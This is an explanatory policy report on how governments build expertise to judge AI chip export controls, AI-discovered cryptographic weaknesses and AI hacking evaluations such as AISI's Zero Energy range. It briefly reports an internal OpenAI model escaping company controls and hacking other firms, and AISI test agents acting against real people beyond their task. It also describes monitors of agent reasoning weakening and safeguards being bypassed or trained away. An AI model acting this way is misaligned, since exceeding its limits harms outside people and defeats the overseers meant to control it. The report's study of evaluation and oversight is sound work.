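# How governments build the expertise to assess geopolitical risks from advanced AI and the supply of AI chips

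## AI chips, export controls and the decisions governments face

State-level expertise on advanced AI is the knowledge that a national government can draw on when it makes policy about AI models and hardware. Most of the relevant facts sit outside government. Companies know what their own models can do, chip firms know roughly where they shipped their products, and foreign governments know what their own laboratories are working on. Officials still have to decide who may buy which chip, often quickly. The fullest public record of such decisions is the history of US export controls on AI chips. An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The history is hard to follow without some idea of what the chips do and how firms make them.

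### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using an enormous quantity of examples until the model's outputs are good. Running the trained model, called inference, uses the parameters to calculate the answer to a user's question one fragment of text at a time. Both training and inference require more multiplication and addition than ordinary processors can manage, so developers use AI chips, which perform huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work.

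A developer who wants more training compute can buy more chips, buy better ones or run them for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer runs, as cited in *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Washington think tank IAPS. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a frontier project (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist. Compute still matters after training because it limits how many people or automated agents can use a model at once.

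A government that wants to slow a rival's AI tends to look at chips first because they are easier to control than algorithms or trained models, which can be sent electronically. A hundred thousand chips have to be shipped as freight, and the shipment has a manufacturer, a price and a customs form.

AI chips are awkward to count because one chip may do several times the work of another. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database computes it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers that the chip multiplies, and "dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 can perform roughly 4,600 trillion such operations per second and the H100 roughly 2,000 trillion,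 so one TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e.

The H100e unit is based on specification sheets, and real performance can differ. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its larger and faster memory means it can answer users' requests faster. The gap between specified and real performance is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity as usually measured had grown 2.6-fold. The newer measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

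### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's H200 is a useful example of how AI chips are made because much of the recent policy concerns it. Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no chip factories, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC fabricates nearly all the world's leading AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them, and most of its plants are in Taiwan.

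Inside the plant, lithography machines use light to print the chip's pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it, which can weigh 165 tons each. Printing is one step in fabrication. TSMC deposits materials, prints the pattern and etches it, repeating these steps for each layer until the wafer holds a grid of finished processors, called logic dies. It then cuts the dies apart.

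The logic die in an AI chip is of little use unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic die, supplies that data and is the chip's most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic into one unit using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explorer assumes that the logic wafer is finished about 12 weeks before the chip is sold, and the packaging and memory work about 8 weeks before.

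Contract manufacturers, the largest of which is Taiwan's Foxconn, then mount the packaged chips in servers with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. A server typically holds eight H200s. The servers go to data centres, where a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a site with 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2, in the US state of Tennessee.

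Huawei's Ascend chips travel a different road. US controls cut the company off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls on AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The law also covers goods that never enter the United States if the factory that made them relied on US technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the German firm Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million because two subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to Huawei without a US licence. The same principle lets the US government regulate chips made in a Taiwanese factory.

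Early controls on China covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, which its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes as a control on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items. Nvidia responded by selling China slower versions of its best products. In October 2023 BIS tightened the technical limits to cover those versions too, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

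In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a framework for chip exports worldwide, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners needed no licence, a middle group could expect approval, and China and others in the third tier could expect refusal. On 13 May, two days before the 15 May deadline for companies to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

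In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, but that summer it said it would approve the sales after all. President Trump did deny China the B30A, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In December 2025 he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

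BIS wrote that decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Applications to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would now judge them case by case, subject to conditions. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, an outside laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. A presidential proclamation the next day added a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.

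Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that shipments had ended but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By then, shipments needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

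The newest rule covers the renting of AI chips. From 2023 a company based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips for use in any country, but it seemed free to rent time on them in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links their rise to this rental trade. BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or some twenty other restricted countries.

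The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit width of the numbers. An H100 has about 16,000 units (2,000 times 8), so the limit is about 750 H100s, worth roughly $25 million at their launch price. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips a frontier project needs.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's remaining provisions. Exporters must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not supply it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is American and files reports. In July, BIS had approved licence-free chip deliveries to the government of the United Arab Emirates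 and certain companies there, but the rule limits these deliveries to entities on an approved list. It also removes the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

BIS's power to regulate the renting of AI chips is disputed. The agency maintains that its existing controls covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), however, cites earlier BIS guidance that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and the agency's support for a bill that would have given it this power. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. According to the announcement of BIS's rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, directed and wrote it.

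Congress is close to adding more export controls. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that Dutch and Japanese firms can sell to China. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

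### Four questions behind the decisions

Each of these measures depended on a technical judgement by someone in government. These judgements fall under four questions.

Export controls can require officials to judge what AI models can do. The Diffusion Rule required licences for the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private, so officials had to decide which models would be dangerous in foreign hands. They set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, which measures the computation used to train a model and is only a rough guide to whether the model can help someone break into a network. The November 2026 rule dropped the control on weights but still involves a judgement about capability, because it exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reason, given in *Addressing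 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that these systems do not pose the same threat.

The H200 decision depended on what other countries are building. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors. That is a good argument if Huawei can soon make comparable chips in quantity, because a ban would then lose American firms sales while barely delaying China. If Huawei cannot, every licensed H200 gives China computing capacity it could not produce itself. Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, supports the second view, at least for now, because the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A single site is not conclusive evidence, however, and Beijing has been weighing the same question, restricting H200 imports to push its companies towards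 domestic chips.

BIS named five countries in November 2026 because it judged that they had a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. To choose those five, it needed some picture of who imports chips, who owns the data centres and who logs in to them, but estimates of smuggling alone vary several-fold.

Governments setting export controls need to know which foreign suppliers their manufacturers cannot replace. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half-owned by firms already on it. In October China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and the permanent magnets that contain them. Both sides backed off after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November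 10* (2025) reports that the US suspended its new rule for a year. Suspending the rule in exchange for access to Chinese materials made sense only if American manufacturers could not soon have found them elsewhere. Washington faced the problem again in November 2026. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the latest chip curbs as its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States neared its end.

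US lawmakers drafting the Match Act had to consider how much Chinese chip factories depend on ASML's engineers. An earlier text would have barred the engineers from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version now in the defence bill lets them do so if the US government gives permission. The value of that permission depends on how long a Chinese factory could keep the machines running without the engineers.

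## What government expertise means and the case for building it

To decide such a question well and act on the answer, a government needs four things that people often confuse. Information means having the data. Expertise means being able to judge what the data mean and notice what is missing. Authority means being allowed to act. Capacity means having enough people, and good enough systems, to act in time.

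BIS needs all four to enforce its rule on rented chips. The rule gives BIS information, by requiring exporters to disclose who a foreign data centre's customers are, and the authority to refuse a licence. BIS needs expertise to recognise that a small trading company has no plausible use for 2,000 AI chips. It also needs enough licensing officers, or it will either delay legitimate sales or approve applications that nobody has read closely.

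Officials who have data are least able to judge them when a company reports on itself. Suppose a developer tells an official in a safety report that its new model gave hackers little help in tests. The official can read the whole report and still not know whether the developer tested the version it uses internally, whether it gave the model the software tools a hacker would, or how many attempts it allowed. The report doesn't flag these omissions, so the official has to know what a good test involves to notice them.

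The Institute for Progress gives an example of an incident that a developer may lawfully leave out of its reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models, including models they use only internally. One such model at OpenAI got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. A longer report would not have helped an inexperienced official, but an experienced one might notice that a report left out incidents inside the company and ask about them. The government would still need the authority to make OpenAI answer and the capacity to check the answer before the next model arrived.

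### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

In early December 2026 the US government disclosed that it had learned of an important AI capability from AI companies. According to a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, each company discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that would take an eavesdropper too long to solve. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and have not published their methods.

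The government had known for months that AI might become able to break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told two agencies that their models were advancing on the relevant mathematics much faster than expected. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

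On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026).

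The government depended on the companies' goodwill for information. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily show officials a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but rules out compulsory licensing. ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba* reported that Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, was still negotiating with developers for "access to all the models". The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, but it would have been unlikely to say so.

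Expertise was the government's strong point. The NSA has employed cryptographers for decades, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could also judge the work. The Centre's technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The government had much less authority. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to limit further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. The companies' joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Which side is right depends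 largely on how close Chinese laboratories are to finding the weaknesses on their own. If they are close, a pause delays defenders and achieves little. If they are far behind, theft is their quickest route, so it makes sense to limit the work to fewer people.

Acting on the warning takes more capacity than issuing it did. A separate order from June gives federal bodies until 2030 to replace the encryption keys on their most important systems and until 2031 to replace digital signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The later federal deadlines matter because foreign governments are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it in the future, so a message sent in 2029 with the old methods may not stay secret.

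### The argument for experts inside government

Governments could leave technical judgement to companies, or to universities and research groups. The argument for employing their own experts has five premises:

1. Important decisions turn on technical facts.
2. Those who hold the facts have interests in the outcome.
3. Outside analysts lack secret and proprietary data.
4. A government can acquire the skill at a reasonable cost.
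5. Leaders will use the result.

The history of chip controls supports the claim about technical facts only in part. The H200 decision depended partly on what Huawei could make, but it also involved weighing American revenue against American security, which no engineer can settle. The Trump administration reversed its halt on H20 sales within months, and Huawei's factories cannot have changed much in that time. Better estimates would have shown officials the likely downsides of each option, but officials would still have had to choose.

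Companies have interests in what governments decide. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, argues against export controls on products that Nvidia sells. In the cryptography case, companies did volunteer awkward news, but they chose what to disclose and when, and officials could not have known what they held back.

A more troubling reply is that government experts have interests too. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), a partisan article, gives a well-documented example. Papers Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the NSA had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a federal encryption standard. Anyone who knew the flaw could predict the supposedly random numbers used to protect messages. The government's standards body, NIST, dropped the generator in 2014. The following year the House voted 383 to 43 to stop NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA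 to alter encryption standards, though the provision never became law. Its sponsor, the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, now expects AI to expose more such back doors.

The NSA both reads foreign messages and advises the public on which flaws matter. This dual role is a reason to have competent people in more than one agency, with different jobs, rather than to trust the companies.

#### What outside researchers can and cannot see

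Independent researchers already produce good public estimates, and Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips is nearly indispensable to officials. If outsiders do this work well and publish it for free, a government office that repeats it looks like a waste of money.

Two discoveries that became public within days of each other show where this objection holds. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research in which an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to the mathematics of lattices, on which two of the new post-quantum standards depend. Anthropic had already shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* summarises the cryptographers' verdict. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell judged that running the algorithm against lattice schemes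 would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Christopher Peikert of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards. Within days anyone could read a competent, independent assessment without a government having to supply it.

The weaknesses that worried the NSA were separate, and OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to them. The NSA did not say which systems they affected. Academic cryptographers are as capable as they were on 30 November, but they cannot check whether the official reassurance is sound without seeing the mathematics, whereas an official with a security clearance can check it.

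Outsiders cannot see much of what governments want to know about AI. The Institute for Progress lists measurements that would show how far companies have automated their own research, including the gap in ability between released and internal models, how often a human reviews an AI's work, and how compute is divided between experiments and customers. Companies disclose most of this voluntarily or not at all. In August 2026, Epoch AI's public tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress, while Anthropic's own measurements suggested that progress had sped up with its newest models. An official with only the public figures could not determine whether progress had accelerated.

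Experts can get access without working for the government. Anthropic, for example, let professors see its lattice results, though it could have chosen not to. The case for in-house experts is therefore strongest where the data are classified or commercially secret, and weak where a civil servant could read what Epoch AI publishes.

#### Pay and the speed of change

No plausible pay reform will let a government outbid the AI industry for its best researchers. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021, emphasizes the cost of talent. It puts the 2025 ceiling at $195,200 for ordinary federal salaries and $250,600 for the most senior posts. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

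A government may not have to match what AI companies spend on staff. An office that checks companies' claims needs people who can design a test and spot a weak one, but far fewer of them than it takes to build a frontier model. Some will accept lower pay, since the America First Policy Institute reports that CAISI's 20 to 30 staff include people who came from frontier AI companies. It also reports that the US Tech Force, a new federal scheme for technologists, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for 1,000 fellowships, though expressing interest doesn't commit anyone to taking a job. The sums are also small relative to the stakes. The Institute for Progress proposes $84 million a year for CAISI, about 3.5% of what Nvidia earned in a single quarter from licensed sales to China.

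The US government is better prepared in cryptography than in most other fields. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, and VandeHei describes the agency as the only federal one with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. That workforce took generations to build, and no government has a comparable one that understands how to train a frontier model.

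The speed of change in AI is a reason to keep permanent staff, even though some of what they know will be out of date within months. Facts such as which model leads or what it scored go stale quickly, but the skill of testing models lasts much longer. Someone who has tested ten models can test the eleventh, whereas a consultant's report on the tenth is soon useless. Permanent staff will only keep this skill if they continue to do technical work instead of spending most of their time in meetings.

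The America First Policy Institute goes further and argues that a small office could have foreseen today's shortage of electricity for data centres. Researchers had shown by 2020 that language models improve predictably with more compute, and by 2022 graphs clearly showed the growth in compute. The argument relies partly on hindsight, because many steady trends break and the institute chose ones that continued. The institute would model the office on Epoch AI, which drew those graphs from public data without being part of any government. The US government lacked someone on staff whose job was to read them and tell the energy department.

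### Whether leaders listen: the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members their own technical experts. In earlier debates over supersonic airliners and missile defence, members had depended on the executive branch for their facts. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the OTA. With about 200 staff and a budget that reached some $22 million a year, it produced around 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to computer security. Outside specialists and interest groups advised on each study, which set out options for Congress without recommending one.

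Some of this work clearly influenced legislation. In 1983 OTA found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. Other work drew opposition. A 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. President Reagan had held out hope that his missile defence programme would provide such a shield. Defence officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it.

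Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target because it was small and few voters supported it. Its studies also often took more than a year, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Critics said it duplicated the work of other bodies, and some conservatives thought it leaned left. Congress withdrew its funding in 1995 and the office closed that September, although the law that created it was never repealed.

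Nothing directly replaced OTA, which Congress had closed to save $22 million a year. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer members' questions, and the National Academies continued to produce commissioned studies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began making technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Congress thus took most of 25 years to rebuild part of what it had closed.

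More recent cases also support the pessimists. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems. NIST finished its report but never published it, reportedly to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The US government has also dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, lists the board's closure among the losses that have made the government less able to deal with risks to AI systems.

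The premise that leaders will use expert advice is the weakest of the five. They did use it in December 2026, when the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. But the NSA had an urgent finding and could publish the warning itself. OTA had neither advantage, and a study that takes a year would be useless to an official with 30 days to look at a model. AI experts in government mostly need to work quickly and have access to whoever decides, though a leader can still close an office whose advice is unwelcome.

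### Whether expertise invites overregulation

One objection to building this expertise is that a government that can inspect AI models may start deciding which ones the public can use. VandeHei's reporting makes this objection harder to dismiss. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, although the June order expressly disclaims any power to license models. An agency with enough expertise seems able to gain authority that no law gave it, because companies hesitate to refuse.

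Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* acknowledges that secret testing does little for public confidence and points out that nobody approves medicines that way. It argues that the tests are mainly useful for helping the government prepare early for what is coming. That purpose would be modest and defensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials keep to it.

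Supporters of government expertise reply that politicians will regulate anyway, and that ignorant regulation is worse. The Institute for Progress fears that a frightened public would demand crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Officials who understood the risk could restrict only the dangerous activity. Expertise can also help them identify rules to repeal, and it doesn't require regulatory power. OTA ran for two decades without the power to forbid anything. These are good arguments for an office that studies and advises, but they do little to justify one that blocks models by private request. The limits on the office's powers should therefore be public, even when its findings have to stay secret.

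### Two political routes to the same agency

The Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute start from very different positions, but both want Congress to give CAISI secure funding of tens of millions of dollars a year.

The Institute for Progress starts from a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow, or "pace", automated AI research. It considers the danger uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and wants officials to be able to recognise it. Under its proposal, CAISI would place staff inside AI companies, advise a senior White House or cabinet official directly and inform export controls. The America First Policy Institute starts from the goal of winning a race against China. It argues that federal ignorance delays useful deregulation and slows agencies' adoption of AI.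 It would make CAISI a "front door" through which companies could ask the government for help, and have it argue abroad against foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act.

The Institute for Progress worries about a regulatory apparatus that concentrates power in a few companies, while the America First Policy Institute worries about future administrations and wants Congress to bar CAISI from any work on diversity, equity and inclusion.

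The agreement between the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute shows that people can want a government that understands AI without thinking AI is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the plan would work, since both groups are advocates and neither has tested whether a larger CAISI would change decisions. They would also disagree about a company that preferred not to report an incident. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make developers report serious incidents, including those involving internal models, while the America First Policy Institute would have CAISI receive confidential reports from companies that choose to send them.

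## Testing what AI models can do

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), learn what a model can do mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests that give the model tasks and score the results. Hacking is well suited to evaluation because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded.

### From a threat to a judgement

An evaluation starts by identifying who might misuse a model and what harm they might do with it. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to break into a company's network and take over its administrators' accounts. AISI's early cyber tests adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a hacker exploits a deliberate flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles matched real threats poorly because they were small and seldom included the monitoring that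 an intruder has to avoid. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work its way through.

The evaluators then build tasks that stand in for the threat. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that a data analyst might manage to 8 that usually take a decade of security experience. It also describes The Last Ones, a simulated network for testing a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Some tasks have to stay secret because a developer could train a model on published ones. CAISI, for example, keeps its PortBench test private. In PortBench, a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how well the new version works.

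A model can fail a task it is capable of because it lacks tools, time or good instructions, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability. CAISI runs models inside a program that lets them type commands and read the output, and allows them about a million tokens (fragments of text) on some of the harder tasks. Small choices in the setup can also affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a Chinese model, mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the developer's prompt.

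Safeguards can distort a result even more. Companies put filters around their public models to block dangerous requests, so CAISI measured the ability of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with those filters switched off. Testing only the public version would measure the filters and could badly underrate the model. Even a careful test shows only the minimum a model can do, since someone with a bigger budget or better tools may get more out of it.

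A score of 44% means little until evaluators compare it with something, commonly the performance of people or earlier models. To compare models with people, AISI estimates the longest task a model can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Three months before, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. CAISI compares models with earlier ones to estimate how far behind China is.

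A test score doesn't show how serious a risk is, so someone has to decide what level of ability would change a decision. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has deliberately closed the usual ways in. How well protected a system must be to count as hardened is a matter of opinion, and it affects how to interpret AISI's most striking result.

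### The Zero Energy range

In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The corporate, management and research machines have separate systems of Windows accounts and run security software. Nobody deliberately added a weakness for the models to find. A model starts at a hacker's workstation on the network with no login details, and must recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

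AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

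Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The models' safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the simulation software. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Other conditions made the attack harder, since the range had no real staff to trick and none of the old, neglected machines found on most company networks. AISI also thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

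Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also does not show that a model could get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security the Centre usually finds there.

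Tests by Irregular, a private evaluator, help show how Astra might fare against defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. However, it scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy, where Astra succeeded and Sol failed, had no security team to evade, so it mostly did not test the one skill in which Irregular found no improvement.

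Irregular also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. By contrast, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers its result to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's toughest targets were tougher than Zero Energy. An official acting on the rating needs to know what each evaluator meant by "hardened" and which meaning is closer to the systems the government wants to protect.

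### Ability, tendency and effect

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, and both differ from what happens once people use it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but it refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested ways of talking it into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less capable at hacking, refused only 59%. The refusals offer a government some reassurance about ordinary customers, but the break-ins are more relevant to the risk of someone stealing a copy of the model, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can often train the refusals away.

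Refusals also depend on how a request looks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused when given ten tasks that involved building an attack on a web browser's software.

AISI learned about another tendency by accident. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. A score for hacking ability would not have measured this behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened.

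Evaluators usually catch such behaviour with a monitor, often a second AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A test in which the monitor flags nothing is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model behaves well.

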